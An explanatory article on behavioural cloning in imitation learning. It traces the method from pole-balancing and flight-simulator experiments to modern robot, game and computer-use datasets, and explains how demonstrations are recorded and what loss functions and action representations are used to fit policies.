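# Behavioural cloning: learning a policy from a trainer's recorded actions

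## What behavioural cloning is and where it came from

Behavioural cloning builds an automatic controller by copying someone who can already do the task. A computer records the person's actions and the circumstances of each one, and a learning program then looks for a rule that gives the same actions in the same circumstances. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that works from examples of skilled behaviour. *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from the University of New South Wales group that did much of the early work, describes the method as a way to capture "subcognitive" skills. These are skills, like riding a bicycle, that people have without being able to explain exactly how they do them.

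### The pole and the cart

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reported an experiment with one such skill. Eight students had to control a simulated cart with a one-metre pole balanced on top. They could only push the cart left or right, always with the same force. The cart started two metres from the middle of its track, and the task was to bring it to the middle and keep it there for two seconds without dropping the pole. The students did not know they were controlling a cart and pole. They saw four bars on a screen, labelled A, B, C and D, which stood for the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's rotation speed. Each student had 150 attempts, with the simulation slowed to an eighth of its normal speed.

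Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. They spent about a week on it, using introspection and trials on the simulator, and wrote numerous versions of about thirty lines each. None completed the task. The last one came close, moving the cart to the centre, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart down.

Classical control theory gives a working program that fits on a single line. It multiplies each of the four numbers by a suitable constant, adds up the results, and pushes left or right according to the sign of the sum. The students could do the task and could program, but they could not turn their skill into a working program. They reported that some of their decisions were "reflex and we are probably not aware of them". They also said they had paid attention to how long a bar had kept moving in one direction,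 which their program could not do because it had only the current four values. Similarly, in an earlier study by Urbančič and Bratko, crane operators' instructions contained phrases like "a little before the next minimum", and nobody managed to turn those instructions into a working controller.

Later one of the two students, Andrej Zalar, recorded himself doing the task twice, starting from opposite sides of the track, and gave the first ten seconds of each run to a program called RETIS. RETIS produces regression trees, which split the possible situations into a few regions and use a simple formula in each. Zalar obtained many different working controllers from these twenty seconds of behaviour. One had just three regions, divided by the position of the cart, and in each region it used a weighted sum of the four numbers.

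The comparison with the failed week of programming is not quite fair. By the time Zalar made the two recordings, he knew that the system was a pole on a cart, and he could watch an animated picture of it instead of four bars. Perhaps he could have written a better program by then too. He also took care to perform cleanly, as if for a pupil. Even so, the runs contained small inconsistencies, and he had to choose the settings of RETIS carefully. So the experiment shows that twenty seconds of good recordings can be enough for a task of this size, but not that any recording of any skilled person will do.

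### States, actions and policies

The *state* is the condition of the controlled system at one moment, in this example the four numbers. The *action* is what the person or program at the controls does at that moment, here the push. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every state. Zalar's regression tree was a policy, and so was the Pascal program that dropped the pole, because a policy doesn't have to perform well. A *demonstration*, called a "trace" in papers from the 1990s, is one recorded run of the task, stored as a sequence of state-action pairs.

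The *trainer* is whoever or whatever produced the recorded actions, and the *clone* is the policy that the learning program fits to them. Many papers call the trainer an "expert", which is a little misleading because the method doesn't require the trainer to be good at the task or to be a person. RETIS had the whole state, all four numbers, but a program that steers a car from a camera picture has only part of the state, which researchers call the *observation*.

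With these terms the recipe is short. Collect pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (s_N, a_N), where each s is a state and each a is the action the trainer took in it. Zalar's two runs gave 999 pairs. Then decide what sort of policy to look for, such as regression trees of a limited size, and among those choose the policy π that makes the total

ℓ(π(s₁), a₁) + ℓ(π(s₂), a₂) + … + ℓ(π(s_N), a_N)

as small as possible. Here π(s) is the action that the policy gives in state s, and ℓ is a penalty for predicting the wrong action, for instance the square of the difference between the predicted force and the recorded one. To use the clone, read off the current state, carry out the action that π gives for it, and repeat.

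This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that fits a program to labelled photographs, except that the labels are actions. The total contains no term for whether the pole stays up. If the clone balances the pole, it does so because the trainer did and the clone's predictions are close enough to the trainer's actions.

Behavioural cloning also ignores the order of the recorded state-action pairs. Bratko gives the usual justification, that the state fully determines the right action, but doubts that this holds for people, who pursue one goal for a while and then switch to another. The recording doesn't show which goal the person is pursuing. The two students had made a similar point about how long a bar had been moving in one direction.

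Zalar's clone did the job, but apparently not in his way. Zalar typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps before he switched. The clone switched at about five times his rate, nearly as often as the simulator allowed, and its runs looked more like those of the one-line textbook controller than like his.

Bratko therefore described the same two recordings more coarsely. Instead of exact numbers he kept only signs (pole leaning left or right, rotating left or right, and so on), and he added the direction of the previous push to give the learning program a little history. After he removed the moments at which none of the signs changed, 400 of the 999 remained. The resulting tree contained a strategy that a person could plausibly follow. Someone already pushing left keeps doing so while the pole rotates left and, once it starts to come back, until it is upright or nearly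 so. The same holds with left and right exchanged.

The cart's position and velocity did not appear in the tree. According to Bratko, this is because a person can move the cart indirectly, by switching a little earlier on one side than on the other so that the pole's wobble drifts in the desired direction. The tree did not specify the exact moment of each switch, so Bratko supplied the timing himself from experiments on the simulator, along with rules for when to drift in each direction. The finished controller produced runs much like Zalar's and worked well with new starting positions and with changes to the cart and pole, though it was far from optimal. Because it was partly handmade, some of its robustness may have come from Bratko's additions rather than from the recordings. Still, the comparison shows that two policies can fit the same trainer and both succeed while working quite differently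 internally.

Behavioural cloning differs from two related methods. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and strengthens those that lead to a higher reward, a number that scores how well the program is doing. For the pole, this could be one point for every moment it stays up, and the program would have to drop the pole many times before it became any good. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, as cloning does, but uses them to infer the trainer's goal, in the form of a reward that would explain the trainer's actions. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a lot of that reward. Cloning requires neither a defined reward nor practice runs, which is a large advantage when a failed run would wreck an aircraft. However, the clone has no goal to guide it. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, point out that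 such rules only react to the present situation, and that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data.

### From early imitators to the name

The idea is older than Zalar's recordings, and researchers tested it on pole balancing from early on. P. E. K. Donaldson's 1960 conference paper "Error decorrelation" described a machine that learned to balance a pole by imitation. *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems* (Widrow and Smith, 1964) used the Adaline, a single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and gives one of two outputs according to the total. Its central point was that once the state of a system is represented as a pattern, learning to control the system is the same problem as learning to classify patterns. Modern behavioural cloning takes largely the same approach. The trainer was a controller that could already balance the pole, rather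 than a person, and the Adaline learned to match its output.

In *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, Chambers and Michie (1969) wanted a person and a program to work out strategies together, each contributing what the other found hard to provide. Part of this was for the program to learn from the person's decisions when balancing a pole. Michie kept returning to pole balancing for decades. He and Chambers had also built BOXES, a program that learned to balance the pole by trial and error, so they used the same task to study both learning from a person and learning by trial and error.

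By the 1980s, expert systems had created a practical reason to study imitation. Companies building these programs, which apply a specialist's rules, usually tried to get the rules by interviewing the specialist, but this often failed. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie retells Sterling and Shapiro's account of interviewing an expert loan officer, who "happily discussed the profiles of particular clients" and how their loans had turned out, but was reluctant to generalise. Michie describes the same limit in work with a chess master, who could list the features of a position that mattered but could not explain how he combined them into a verdict, so a learning program had to do that part. When people can demonstrate a skill but not explain it, a program can learn from records of their demonstrations. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie applied this thinking to physical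 control, again using pole balancing, in a 1990 chapter, "Cognitive models from subcognitive skills".

Bratko credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to Michie's 1993 chapter in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*. According to the chapter's abstract, the "clones" that learning programs derive from recorded behaviour are more transparent and more dependable than the people they came from. This group wanted controllers that worked, and also rules that a person could read, so that less gifted operators could learn an exceptional operator's skill.

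A few years later, Bratko himself was less enthusiastic. By then researchers had cloned pilots in flight simulators, crane operators and operators of machines that cut metal with electric sparks. Each field had produced successful clones, and occasionally one that outperformed its trainer. But a given set of recordings was not guaranteed to yield a good clone, the clones often failed when the task changed slightly, and they gave less insight into the trainer's strategy than their makers had hoped. Bain and Sammut make much the same complaints and add that the rule sets were often very large. Michie's claim seems to have been premature, at least about transparency.

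A second line of work developed separately and rarely used the name at first. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van along a road. Its input was a picture of the road ahead, which gave it hundreds of numbers at each moment instead of four, and its policy was stored as numerical weights that nobody could read as rules. The aim was now largely to reproduce the trainer's skill rather than explain it. Most later work descends from this line. It adopted the Ljubljana and Sydney researchers' name for the method, usually in the American spelling "behavior cloning", but mostly did not use their decision trees.

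In 2026, behavioural cloning is used on systems far larger than a pole and a cart. Robotics researchers record people guiding robot arms by remote control and fit networks that turn camera images into movements. Developers of self-driving cars fit policies to logs of human driving. For agents that play video games or operate office software, the actions are key presses and mouse clicks. Cloning is also one stage of training chat models. After a language model has learned from a large amount of general text, its developers usually train it further on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the trainer is the person or language model that wrote the example answers. Developers often then train the clone further with reinforcement learning.

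## Recording what the trainer does

Collecting state-action pairs was easy for Zalar's pole, because four numbers held the whole state and the only action was a push. With an aircraft, the experimenter has to decide which measurements to keep, when to make an entry, and which moment each action belongs to. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) had to make all of these decisions in *Learning to Fly*. They modified a flight simulator to log a person's actions, ran a learning program on the log, and used the resulting rules as the simulator's autopilot.

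### Ninety flights

Three people flew the same flight plan 30 times each, using a mouse as the control stick and the keyboard for thrust and flaps. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, flew on until they were 32,000 feet from the start, and turned right to a compass heading of about 330 degrees. At a north-south distance of 42,000 feet they turned left, back towards the runway. Then they lined up with it, descended and landed. Bain and Sammut, who retell the experiment in detail, divide the plan into seven stages.

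Each entry in the log held 20 values. Fifteen described the aircraft: its three angles and how fast each was changing, its airspeed and rate of climb, its position and altitude, its fuel, and three yes-or-no values (on the ground, stalled, over the acceleration limit). The other five recorded the controls: the rollers, which bank the aircraft; the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose; the thrust; the flaps; and the rudder, which nobody used. A flight produced up to 1,000 entries, and the whole data set had about 90,000.

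The simulator ran in a loop, reading the controls, updating the aircraft and redrawing the instruments. It made an entry only when a control setting had changed. To bank left, a pilot pushes the stick left for a moment and then centres it, because the aircraft keeps rolling for as long as the stick is over. The simulator logged every position the stick passed through on the way out and back, so one push might be recorded as 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, even though the pilot chose only the 3 and the final 0. Because small stick movements would have swamped the rest of the data, a filter kept only the points where the stick was steady or had reached an extreme, identified by the derivative of its position crossing zero.

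The team then cut each pilot's log into the seven stages and prepared four data sets per stage, one for each control in use, which led to 28 decision trees per pilot. The learning program, C4.5, could predict only named categories, so a preprocessor divided each control's settings into ranges such as "pitch up 1" (gentle) and "pitch up 5" (large). It based the ranges on how often a given pilot used each setting. Badly chosen ranges would have made the clone's control too coarse or too fine. Hand-written code decided when one stage ended and the next began, so the clones learned only how to fly each stage.

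### What the pilot was reacting to

A pilot who pulls back the stick is responding to something that happened a little earlier. Bain and Sammut put human response times to sudden events in flight at one second or more. By then the aircraft's state has changed, and it may have little to do with why the pilot pulled the stick. If the log pairs each action with the state at the moment of the action, the learning program has to find a rule connecting actions with states that did not prompt them.

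The remedy was a circular buffer, a fixed-length list in which each new item overwrites the oldest. On every pass through its loop, the simulator stored the aircraft's current state in the buffer. When the pilot moved a control, the recorder logged the action with a state from some loops earlier. The size of the buffer set this delay. In the notation of the previous section, the recorder replaced the pair (sₜ, aₜ) with (sₜ₋d, aₜ), where d is the delay in loops. Only the measurements of the aircraft were delayed, and each entry held the current settings of the other controls.

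A clone that learns from shifted pairs has to act with the same shift, or it will react too early. When a rule produced an action, the autopilot put it into another buffer and carried it out after a similar delay. A further buffer averaged the most recent settings so that the stick could not jump. This averaging probably produced some of the smoothness these clones became known for.

A constant delay is a crude fix because response times vary a good deal and pilots usually anticipate. They work out where the aircraft will be shortly and prepare their response before the stimulus arrives, in which case no earlier state contains what they are responding to. Bain and Sammut admit that the stimulus can't be known. Still, allowing for the delay seems worthwhile. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut improved their flight clones by compensating for reaction times and for the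 pilot's anticipation of the next goal. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki found the same mismatch between state and action in recordings of people playing games, in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020).

The log left out information that no choice of delay could have recovered. The experimenters told the pilots to steer for a particular point in the scenery, to begin the left turn at the last of the grid marks on the ground, and to keep an "aiming point" near the start of the runway during the descent, but none of these visual cues was among the 20 logged values. The heading and the distances could replace the first two. The aiming point is harder to replace because its position in the pilot's view depends on altitude and distance together, and a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate such a relation with many small steps. The log also did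 not record where on the runway each pilot chose to aim.

### One clone for each pilot

Sammut and colleagues recorded three pilots and built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data, because people can fly the same plan in different ways.

Their example was holding a steady altitude. Speed increases lift, so an aircraft with its nose level still climbs if it is fast enough, and a pilot can hold altitude by adjusting the throttle. This is the preferred method, but nudging the nose up and down with the elevator also works. If the aircraft sank slightly below 2,000 feet, some pilots in the pooled data would only add thrust, while others would only pull back the stick. The learning program builds the thrust and elevator trees independently, so the resulting clone could easily do both at once, or neither.

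Many teams now mix trainers on purpose. *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, comes with 100 demonstrations of each task from four operators, so that the clone does not pick up one person's habits. Teams do this partly because mixing is less risky with modern policies, though it can still do harm. A modern network can often give a probability to each of several good actions, where C4.5 could output only one, and its input may include enough of the recent past to show which style it is continuing.

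Operators also differ in how well they handle the recording equipment. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), a novice and an experienced user of virtual-reality headsets each controlled a humanoid robot through a headset. Carrying a tool took the novice 83 seconds on average and the experienced user 62. Painting took them 169 and 129 seconds, with the same success rate. The exact figures mean little with only two people, but a policy trained on the novice's recordings would presumably have learned the novice's hesitations too.

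### Events and clock ticks

The flight recorder made an entry only when something changed. Zalar's two ten-second runs produced 999 pairs, about fifty a second, whether or not he had just changed direction. Most recording today also uses a fixed rate, typically between 20 and 50 times a second.

With event recording, a calm stretch of flight leaves hardly anything in the log. The pilot may have checked the instruments several times and decided to leave the controls alone, which is also part of the skill. The autopilot had to apply its rules on every loop, even in these sparsely recorded stretches.

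Recording at a fixed rate can fill the data with moments when the trainer does nothing. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recorded people's actions in the building game Minecraft 20 times a second, and 35% of the recorded actions were no action at all. The players were waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing, or fetching a glass of water. Early clones were idle far more than the players, often doing nothing in 95% of frames. Removing idle frames from the data helped. Removing only runs of three or more worked slightly better than removing them all, perhaps because very short pauses are part of ordinary play. However, a clone trained on the filtered data gets few examples of when to wait.

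*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) returned to recording events. Its recorder gives every key press, mouse movement and screen update its own time stamp, and its model predicts the next event and when it will happen. The model doesn't have to produce a long series of empty ticks, and the time of a key press isn't rounded to the nearest twentieth of a second. However, the model now has to get the time right as well as the action.

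### Robots, grippers, cars and screens

For robots, the usual method is teleoperation (remote operation). In the leader-follower version, the operator moves one arm by hand and the robot's arm copies it. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) used this method to collect 250 demonstrations, each 90 to 120 seconds long, at 30 entries a second. Each entry contained the images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint positions of both arms and the speed of the robot's base. The action was read from the leader arm's joints, so it recorded the movement the operator commanded rather than the one the robot achieved. The frames were also labelled by hand with the subtask in progress, much as the 1992 team had divided its flights into stages.

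The robot's position differs from the commanded position because the robot lags behind. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) treats the robot's position at each moment as the command from d steps earlier, where d is measured from teleoperated recordings. The flight recorder had the same problem, but here the delay comes from the machine as well as the person.

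Recordings made by teleoperation can also leave out much of what the operator saw. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, the operator wears a headset with a picture for each eye, while the clone gets a separate picture of only 84 by 84 pixels. The operator may react to a detail that the clone's picture is too coarse to show. Touch is often missing too, although some newer collections, such as the one the robot maker AGIBOT began releasing in 2026, include data from touch sensors.

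Sometimes the recording software causes the gap. The BEHAVIOR-1K team published 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks for a 2025 competition, but it did not store the robot's sensor readings during the original runs. It recreated them later by restoring the simulator's state at each step without running the physics. The recreated readings of how hard each joint was working were wrong, so the team asked people not to train on them.

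Robots are expensive and teleoperating them is slow, so another approach is for the person to do the task without a robot, using a hand-held gripper that carries sensors. The action is the movement of the gripper from one frame to the next. *CosmoH2G* (2026) uses such a device, called UMI, to record complicated movements of objects that would be difficult to teleoperate. These recordings don't show whether a robot could do the same, since a human arm can bend around a shelf in ways that a robot's cannot. According to Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Inside XRZero-G0, a new 2,000-hour open dataset for robotics research*, the company X Square Robot therefore discards motions that would exceed a joint's limits or cause a collision, and plays recordings back on a real robot as a final test. The company reports that ten of these robot-free recordings plus one from a real robot did about as well in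 its tests as real-robot recordings alone.

Cars are easier to log, since the driver's controls already have a position at every moment. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (2026) describes FDM-1, a policy for operating computers that the company trained further on less than an hour of driving. The policy could then make turns around a block in San Francisco. The actions were recorded from arrow keys on a web page as left, right or nothing, so the log contained the direction of steering but not the angle. Even a full log of the wheel and pedals would not show whether a driver slowed down for a bend or for a child on the pavement.

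For computer use and games, a program can record the screen, keyboard and mouse together. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, recorded more than 8,300 hours of play this way, at 20 frames a second, from experienced players with different equipment and playing styles. These recordings seem nearly complete, since players affect the game only through the keyboard and mouse. However, the first clones played badly, even though they predicted the recorded actions well. The players' computers had compressed the video before uploading it, while the clone received uncompressed pictures during play. The team had also used different functions to shrink the pictures in training and in play. A person could not see the difference between the two functions' results, but it affected what the clone did. Using the same function for both and varying the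 colour, blur and noise of the training pictures reduced the problem.

The recording also leaves out what the player was trying to achieve. Yue and colleagues had a commercial model look at stretches of play afterwards and propose an instruction the player could have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". *Player-1* (2026) has a model write a goal for the whole recording and a reason for each action. These are guesses, and a player acting by reflex may have had no reason that could be put into words. Setting the task beforehand is safer. In *ZETA* (2026), players followed set tasks for about half of roughly 4,000 hours of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

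### Recovering missing actions from video

The internet has far more video of people playing games and using software than any team could pay for, but nearly all of it lacks the key presses. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed how to fill them in on a large scale. They paid people 20 dollars an hour to play Minecraft while being recorded, and used 1,962 hours of the recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action taken at each frame of a video.

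This is easier than cloning because the model can use later observations. A clone has to predict the action aₜ from the observations up to that moment, o₁, …, oₜ, while the inverse dynamics model receives the whole sequence, o₁, …, o_T. If the view swings to the right in the next few frames, the model can infer that the player moved the mouse to the right without having to infer the reason. On recordings it had not trained on, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly, and its estimates explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

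Next, the team searched for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They rejected some by their titles and descriptions, then trained a filter on 8,800 hand-sorted images to remove other unsuitable material, such as other game modes or videos with the player's face in a corner. About 70,000 hours remained. The team ran the inverse dynamics model on these in overlapping windows of 128 frames and kept its predictions only for the middle 64, which had enough video on both sides. Finally, they fitted a policy to the labelled videos by ordinary behavioural cloning. Baker and colleagues estimate that 2,000 dollars' worth of recorded play would have been enough for most of their results.

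Choi and colleagues have since measured how much an inverse dynamics model depends on frames from after the action. They trained a single model on 335 hours of recordings from 14 people using 31 games and applications. Without the later frames, the model's estimates of sideways mouse movement barely correlated with the real movements (0.11). Adding a tenth of a second of later video raised the correlation to 0.80 and the accuracy on key presses from 39% to 73%. The team used the model to label another 1,055 hours of video from YouTube. Standard Intelligence trained its labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings from paid contractors and applied it to 11 million hours of screen video.

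*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the guessing by using videos in which players show a small picture of their controller in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program finds this picture and reads the inputs from it. It read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, but was less accurate with the joysticks. The team collected 71,000 hours of such video from more than 1,000 games and kept about 40,000 after dropping stretches in which the player did little. They covered up the controller in the training pictures so that the clone couldn't simply copy the button presses from it. However, the display runs slightly late and doesn't include the player's settings, so the same button may mean "jump" for one player and "attack" for another.

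Inferred actions are least accurate when the input has no visible effect. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) gives the example of a driver steering into a wall, where the wheels turn but the car doesn't. Momentum causes the reverse problem, because the view keeps moving after the player has let go. Copying text changes nothing visible until the user pastes it, perhaps minutes later. A video also shows how far the view turned but not how far the hand moved, because that depends on the mouse settings. In a shooting game that was new to it, Choi and colleagues' model misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of more than three. A short sample of the player's real inputs reduced the error to less than a tenth, but still only about half of the inferred key presses were right.

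How much such errors matter depends on the task. At Standard Intelligence, clones trained on inferred actions were better at pointing and clicking than clones trained on the contractors' real actions, presumably because there was much more video, but they learned typing more slowly. Choi and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when they trained robot policies on top of their game data. Adding the 1,055 hours of inferred actions raised success in a navigation test from 75.3% to 83.3%, but lowered it from 96.6% to 92.2% in a test of handling objects, where small movements matter.

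## Fitting a policy to the recorded actions

Sammut and colleagues used C4.5 to turn their flight logs into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, with an action at the end of each path. C4.5 tries many tests that split the recorded pairs in two, such as whether airspeed is above some value, and keeps the one that best separates the different actions. It then splits each group in the same way until all the pairs in a group have the same action or no further test helps. These final groups are the leaves of the tree.

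### A rule for taking off

One of the 1992 trees controlled the elevator during take-off. With the variable names written out, it looks like this:

```
nose more than 4° up:  stick level
nose 4° up or less:
    airspeed zero:       stick level
    airspeed above zero: pitch up 5
```

Under the first line, the autopilot centres the stick once the nose points more than 4 degrees above the horizon. The second line covers every other case, where the action depends on the airspeed. Under the third line, the autopilot leaves the stick alone if the aircraft is standing still. Under the fourth, it pulls the stick far back ("pitch up 5") if the aircraft is moving. The nose rose to about 11 degrees instead of 4 because the autopilot carried out each action after a delay. The pilot's own climbs were about as steep.

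A pilot explaining a take-off would probably mention the speed at which to pull back the stick. The tree contains no such speed and pulls the stick back as soon as the aircraft moves. This presumably did no harm, because a slow aircraft can't lift off anyway. The event-based log probably also held little about the take-off run, when the pilot was mostly waiting.

The tree is this short because of *pruning*, which removes branches that only a few examples support. Pilots overshoot, correct themselves and sometimes push the stick the wrong way. Without pruning, C4.5 would add branches to reproduce these slips, each covering only a handful of entries. It can avoid this by not splitting small groups further, or by growing the whole tree and then cutting branches that contribute little to its accuracy. Sammut and colleagues pruned lightly at first and tested the tree in the simulator. They then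 pruned more and more heavily until the tree could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest one that could.

Pruning shortens a clone's rules and probably makes its control steadier. However, an action can also be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare. If a pilot recovered from a stall only once in 30 flights, the branch for that recovery would be among the first pruned. Testing the tree in the simulator protects against this only if a stall occurs during the test.

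### Squared error and log loss

Most clones are now neural networks, which calculate an action from the state through several layers of weighted sums. The weights, written θ, determine the action, as the tests do in a decision tree. Training compares the network's predictions with the trainer's actions on a small batch of state-action pairs, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch.

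*Behavioral Cloning (BC)*, a documentation page for the open-source library imitation, applies this to the pole and cart in a worked example of about thirty lines of code. The trainer is a program that learned the task by reinforcement learning. The example records at least 50 of the trainer's runs, joins them into one list of state-action pairs, and trains a small network with a single pass through the list, 32 pairs at a time.

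What counts as an error depends on the kind of action. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual measure is the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

This is the total penalty introduced in the pole example, divided by the number of pairs N. The penalty ℓ is now the squared difference between the policy's action π_θ(sᵢ) and the trainer's action aᵢ, and Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the pairs. The double bars stand for the size of the difference. If an action consists of several numbers, the penalty is the sum of their squared differences.

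For actions that come from a fixed list, such as key presses or words, the policy gives a probability to every item on the list. The usual measure is then the log loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The expression π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives, in state sᵢ, to the action the trainer took. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so it rises steeply as the probability nears zero. Minimising the log loss is the same as maximising Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ). Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this means choosing the weights that make the whole series of recorded actions most probable. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots moving among pedestrians, gives these two formulas as the objectives of behavioural cloning, one for each kind of action.

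The two measures are more closely related than they look. Suppose the policy gives a continuous action a bell-shaped probability curve with its centre at μ(s) and a fixed width σ. Then

−log π(a | s) = (a − μ(s))² / (2σ²) + a constant,

and the weights that minimise the log loss are exactly those that minimise the squared error. A policy trained on squared error is therefore a policy trained on log loss that can only express a single bell curve. A larger network doesn't remove this limit. Course slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish between how complicated a function the network can compute and how complicated a distribution it can output, and only the distribution matters for the problem that follows.

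### The average of left and right

A path leads straight at a tree. In half of the demonstrations the trainer passes it on the left, with a steering action of −1, and in the other half on the right, with +1. The observation just before the turn is the same each time. If the policy gives the action x, its average squared error is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

This is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. Always passing on the left (x = −1) or always passing on the right (x = 1) would give an error of 2, so hitting the tree has half the error of avoiding it on either side. If 70% of the demonstrations went right, the minimum would be at x = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, which may still hit the tree. In general, the action that minimises squared error is the mean of the trainer's actions in that state, which can be an action no trainer would take.

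Fitting a bell curve of adjustable width does not solve the problem, because the best fit is centred at 0 with a width of 1, so straight ahead is still the most probable action.

Now let the policy choose from a list of three actions: left, straight on and right. The lowest possible log loss is 0.69, which the policy reaches by giving them probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. To act, the clone draws one of them at random, and it never drives into the tree. (If it drew afresh at every moment it could still dither in front of the trunk, which is one argument for predicting several actions at once.)

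In practice, a network trained on squared error may settle on one of the options instead of their average, as Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC*. In the tree example, this would be good driving, although the clone would reproduce only one of the trainer's options.

### Bins

The three-item list suggests a simple remedy for continuous actions, which is to cut their range into bins and predict the bin with log loss. The 1992 preprocessor sorted stick positions into bins of this kind. Bins also let developers use the same networks as for language, treating each bin like a word, or "token".

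However, the number of bins grows quickly as actions include more numbers. A robot arm often needs seven for each action: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. With 256 bins for each number, there are 256⁷ combinations, about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is far too many to list. Predicting each number separately avoids the long list but ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Separate thrust and elevator trees would have had the same weakness if they had been trained on pooled data from different pilots.

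The usual solution is to predict the numbers one after another, each with the earlier choices as an additional input:

π(a¹, a², … | s) = π(a¹ | s) × π(a² | s, a¹) × …

This keeps the connection but requires one prediction for every number. Log loss also ignores the order of the bins, so for a given probability on the correct bin, the training loss is the same whether the policy puts the remaining probability on nearby bins or distant ones.

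Rounding also makes a clone act slightly differently from its trainer, even with unlimited demonstrations, because the clone can only use the middle of each bin. These differences may add up. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that they stay harmless if the controlled system meets one condition and the policy meets another.

The system has to be *stable*, which means that if two runs have the same random disturbances but slightly different actions, their states stay close, within a limit that depends only on how much the actions differed. In the strictest version of the condition, the effect of an old difference shrinks by a constant factor at every step. If the factor is one half, a wrong action has about a thousandth of its original effect after ten steps. The speed of a car behaves roughly like this, because air resistance gradually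 removes the effect of a little too much throttle. The pole on its cart is unstable, because a slightly wrong push leaves it with a lean that grows by itself.

The policy has to be *smooth*, meaning that it gives nearly the same probabilities to the same actions in neighbouring states. A policy that goes left with probability 0.50 in one state and 0.51 in a state one centimetre away is smooth, because the two choices need to differ only one time in a hundred. A policy that always gives one definite action in each state is not smooth if that action changes even slightly between neighbouring states. For such policies, Cao and Xie use a relaxed condition that ignores differences between actions below a small tolerance.

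Ordinary bins can satisfy the relaxed condition if the trainer's actions change gradually enough, because rounding never moves an action by more than a small fixed amount. Some robot policies instead use a separate network that learns to compress actions into a limited set of codes that fit the recorded actions well. The rounding error of these learned codes may be small on average but large for a few actions, so that two almost identical actions become very different ones. Cao and Xie constructed an example in which the system is stable, the demonstrations are unlimited and the average rounding error is as small as one likes, yet the clone loses a fixed share of the reward at every step.

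In Cao and Xie's main result for trainers that act partly at random, rounding worsens the clone's performance by at most an amount proportional to H²ε when the conditions hold. H is the horizon, the number of consecutive decisions in a run, and ε is the average rounding error. This guarantee covers the worst case, and a clone of an unstable system may still work well with bins. Cao and Xie recommend plain bins over learned codes, particularly when the trainer always acts the same way in the same state. They cite one supporting result from practice, a 2025 robot policy by Pertsch and colleagues that bins the frequencies of a movement instead of its positions and outperformed learned codes.

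### Mixtures, diffusion and flow

A policy can avoid rounding altogether by adding up several bell curves:

π(a | s) = w₁ · N(a; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ · N(a; μ₂, σ₂) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and width σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The network calculates all these numbers from the state. For the tree, two narrow curves at −1 and +1 with weights of one half are enough. But the developer has to guess the number of curves beforehand, as Bacciu notes in lecture slides for the University of Pisa. Log loss can also keep falling as a curve narrows around a single recorded action and grows taller without limit, so developers usually set a minimum width.

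*Diffusion* policies have no fixed number of options. They start with random noise and turn it into an action in steps. Machado and Antonelo describe the standard procedure. During training, take a recorded action a₀, draw a random number ε from a bell curve, and mix the two:

a_t = √ᾱ_t · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t determines how much noise the action contains. The quantity ᾱ_t is close to 1 when the action is nearly clean and close to 0 when it is almost entirely noise. The network receives the observation, the noisy action a_t and the step number, and predicts the noise ε. The penalty is the squared error of this prediction. To act, the clone starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this until a clean action remains.

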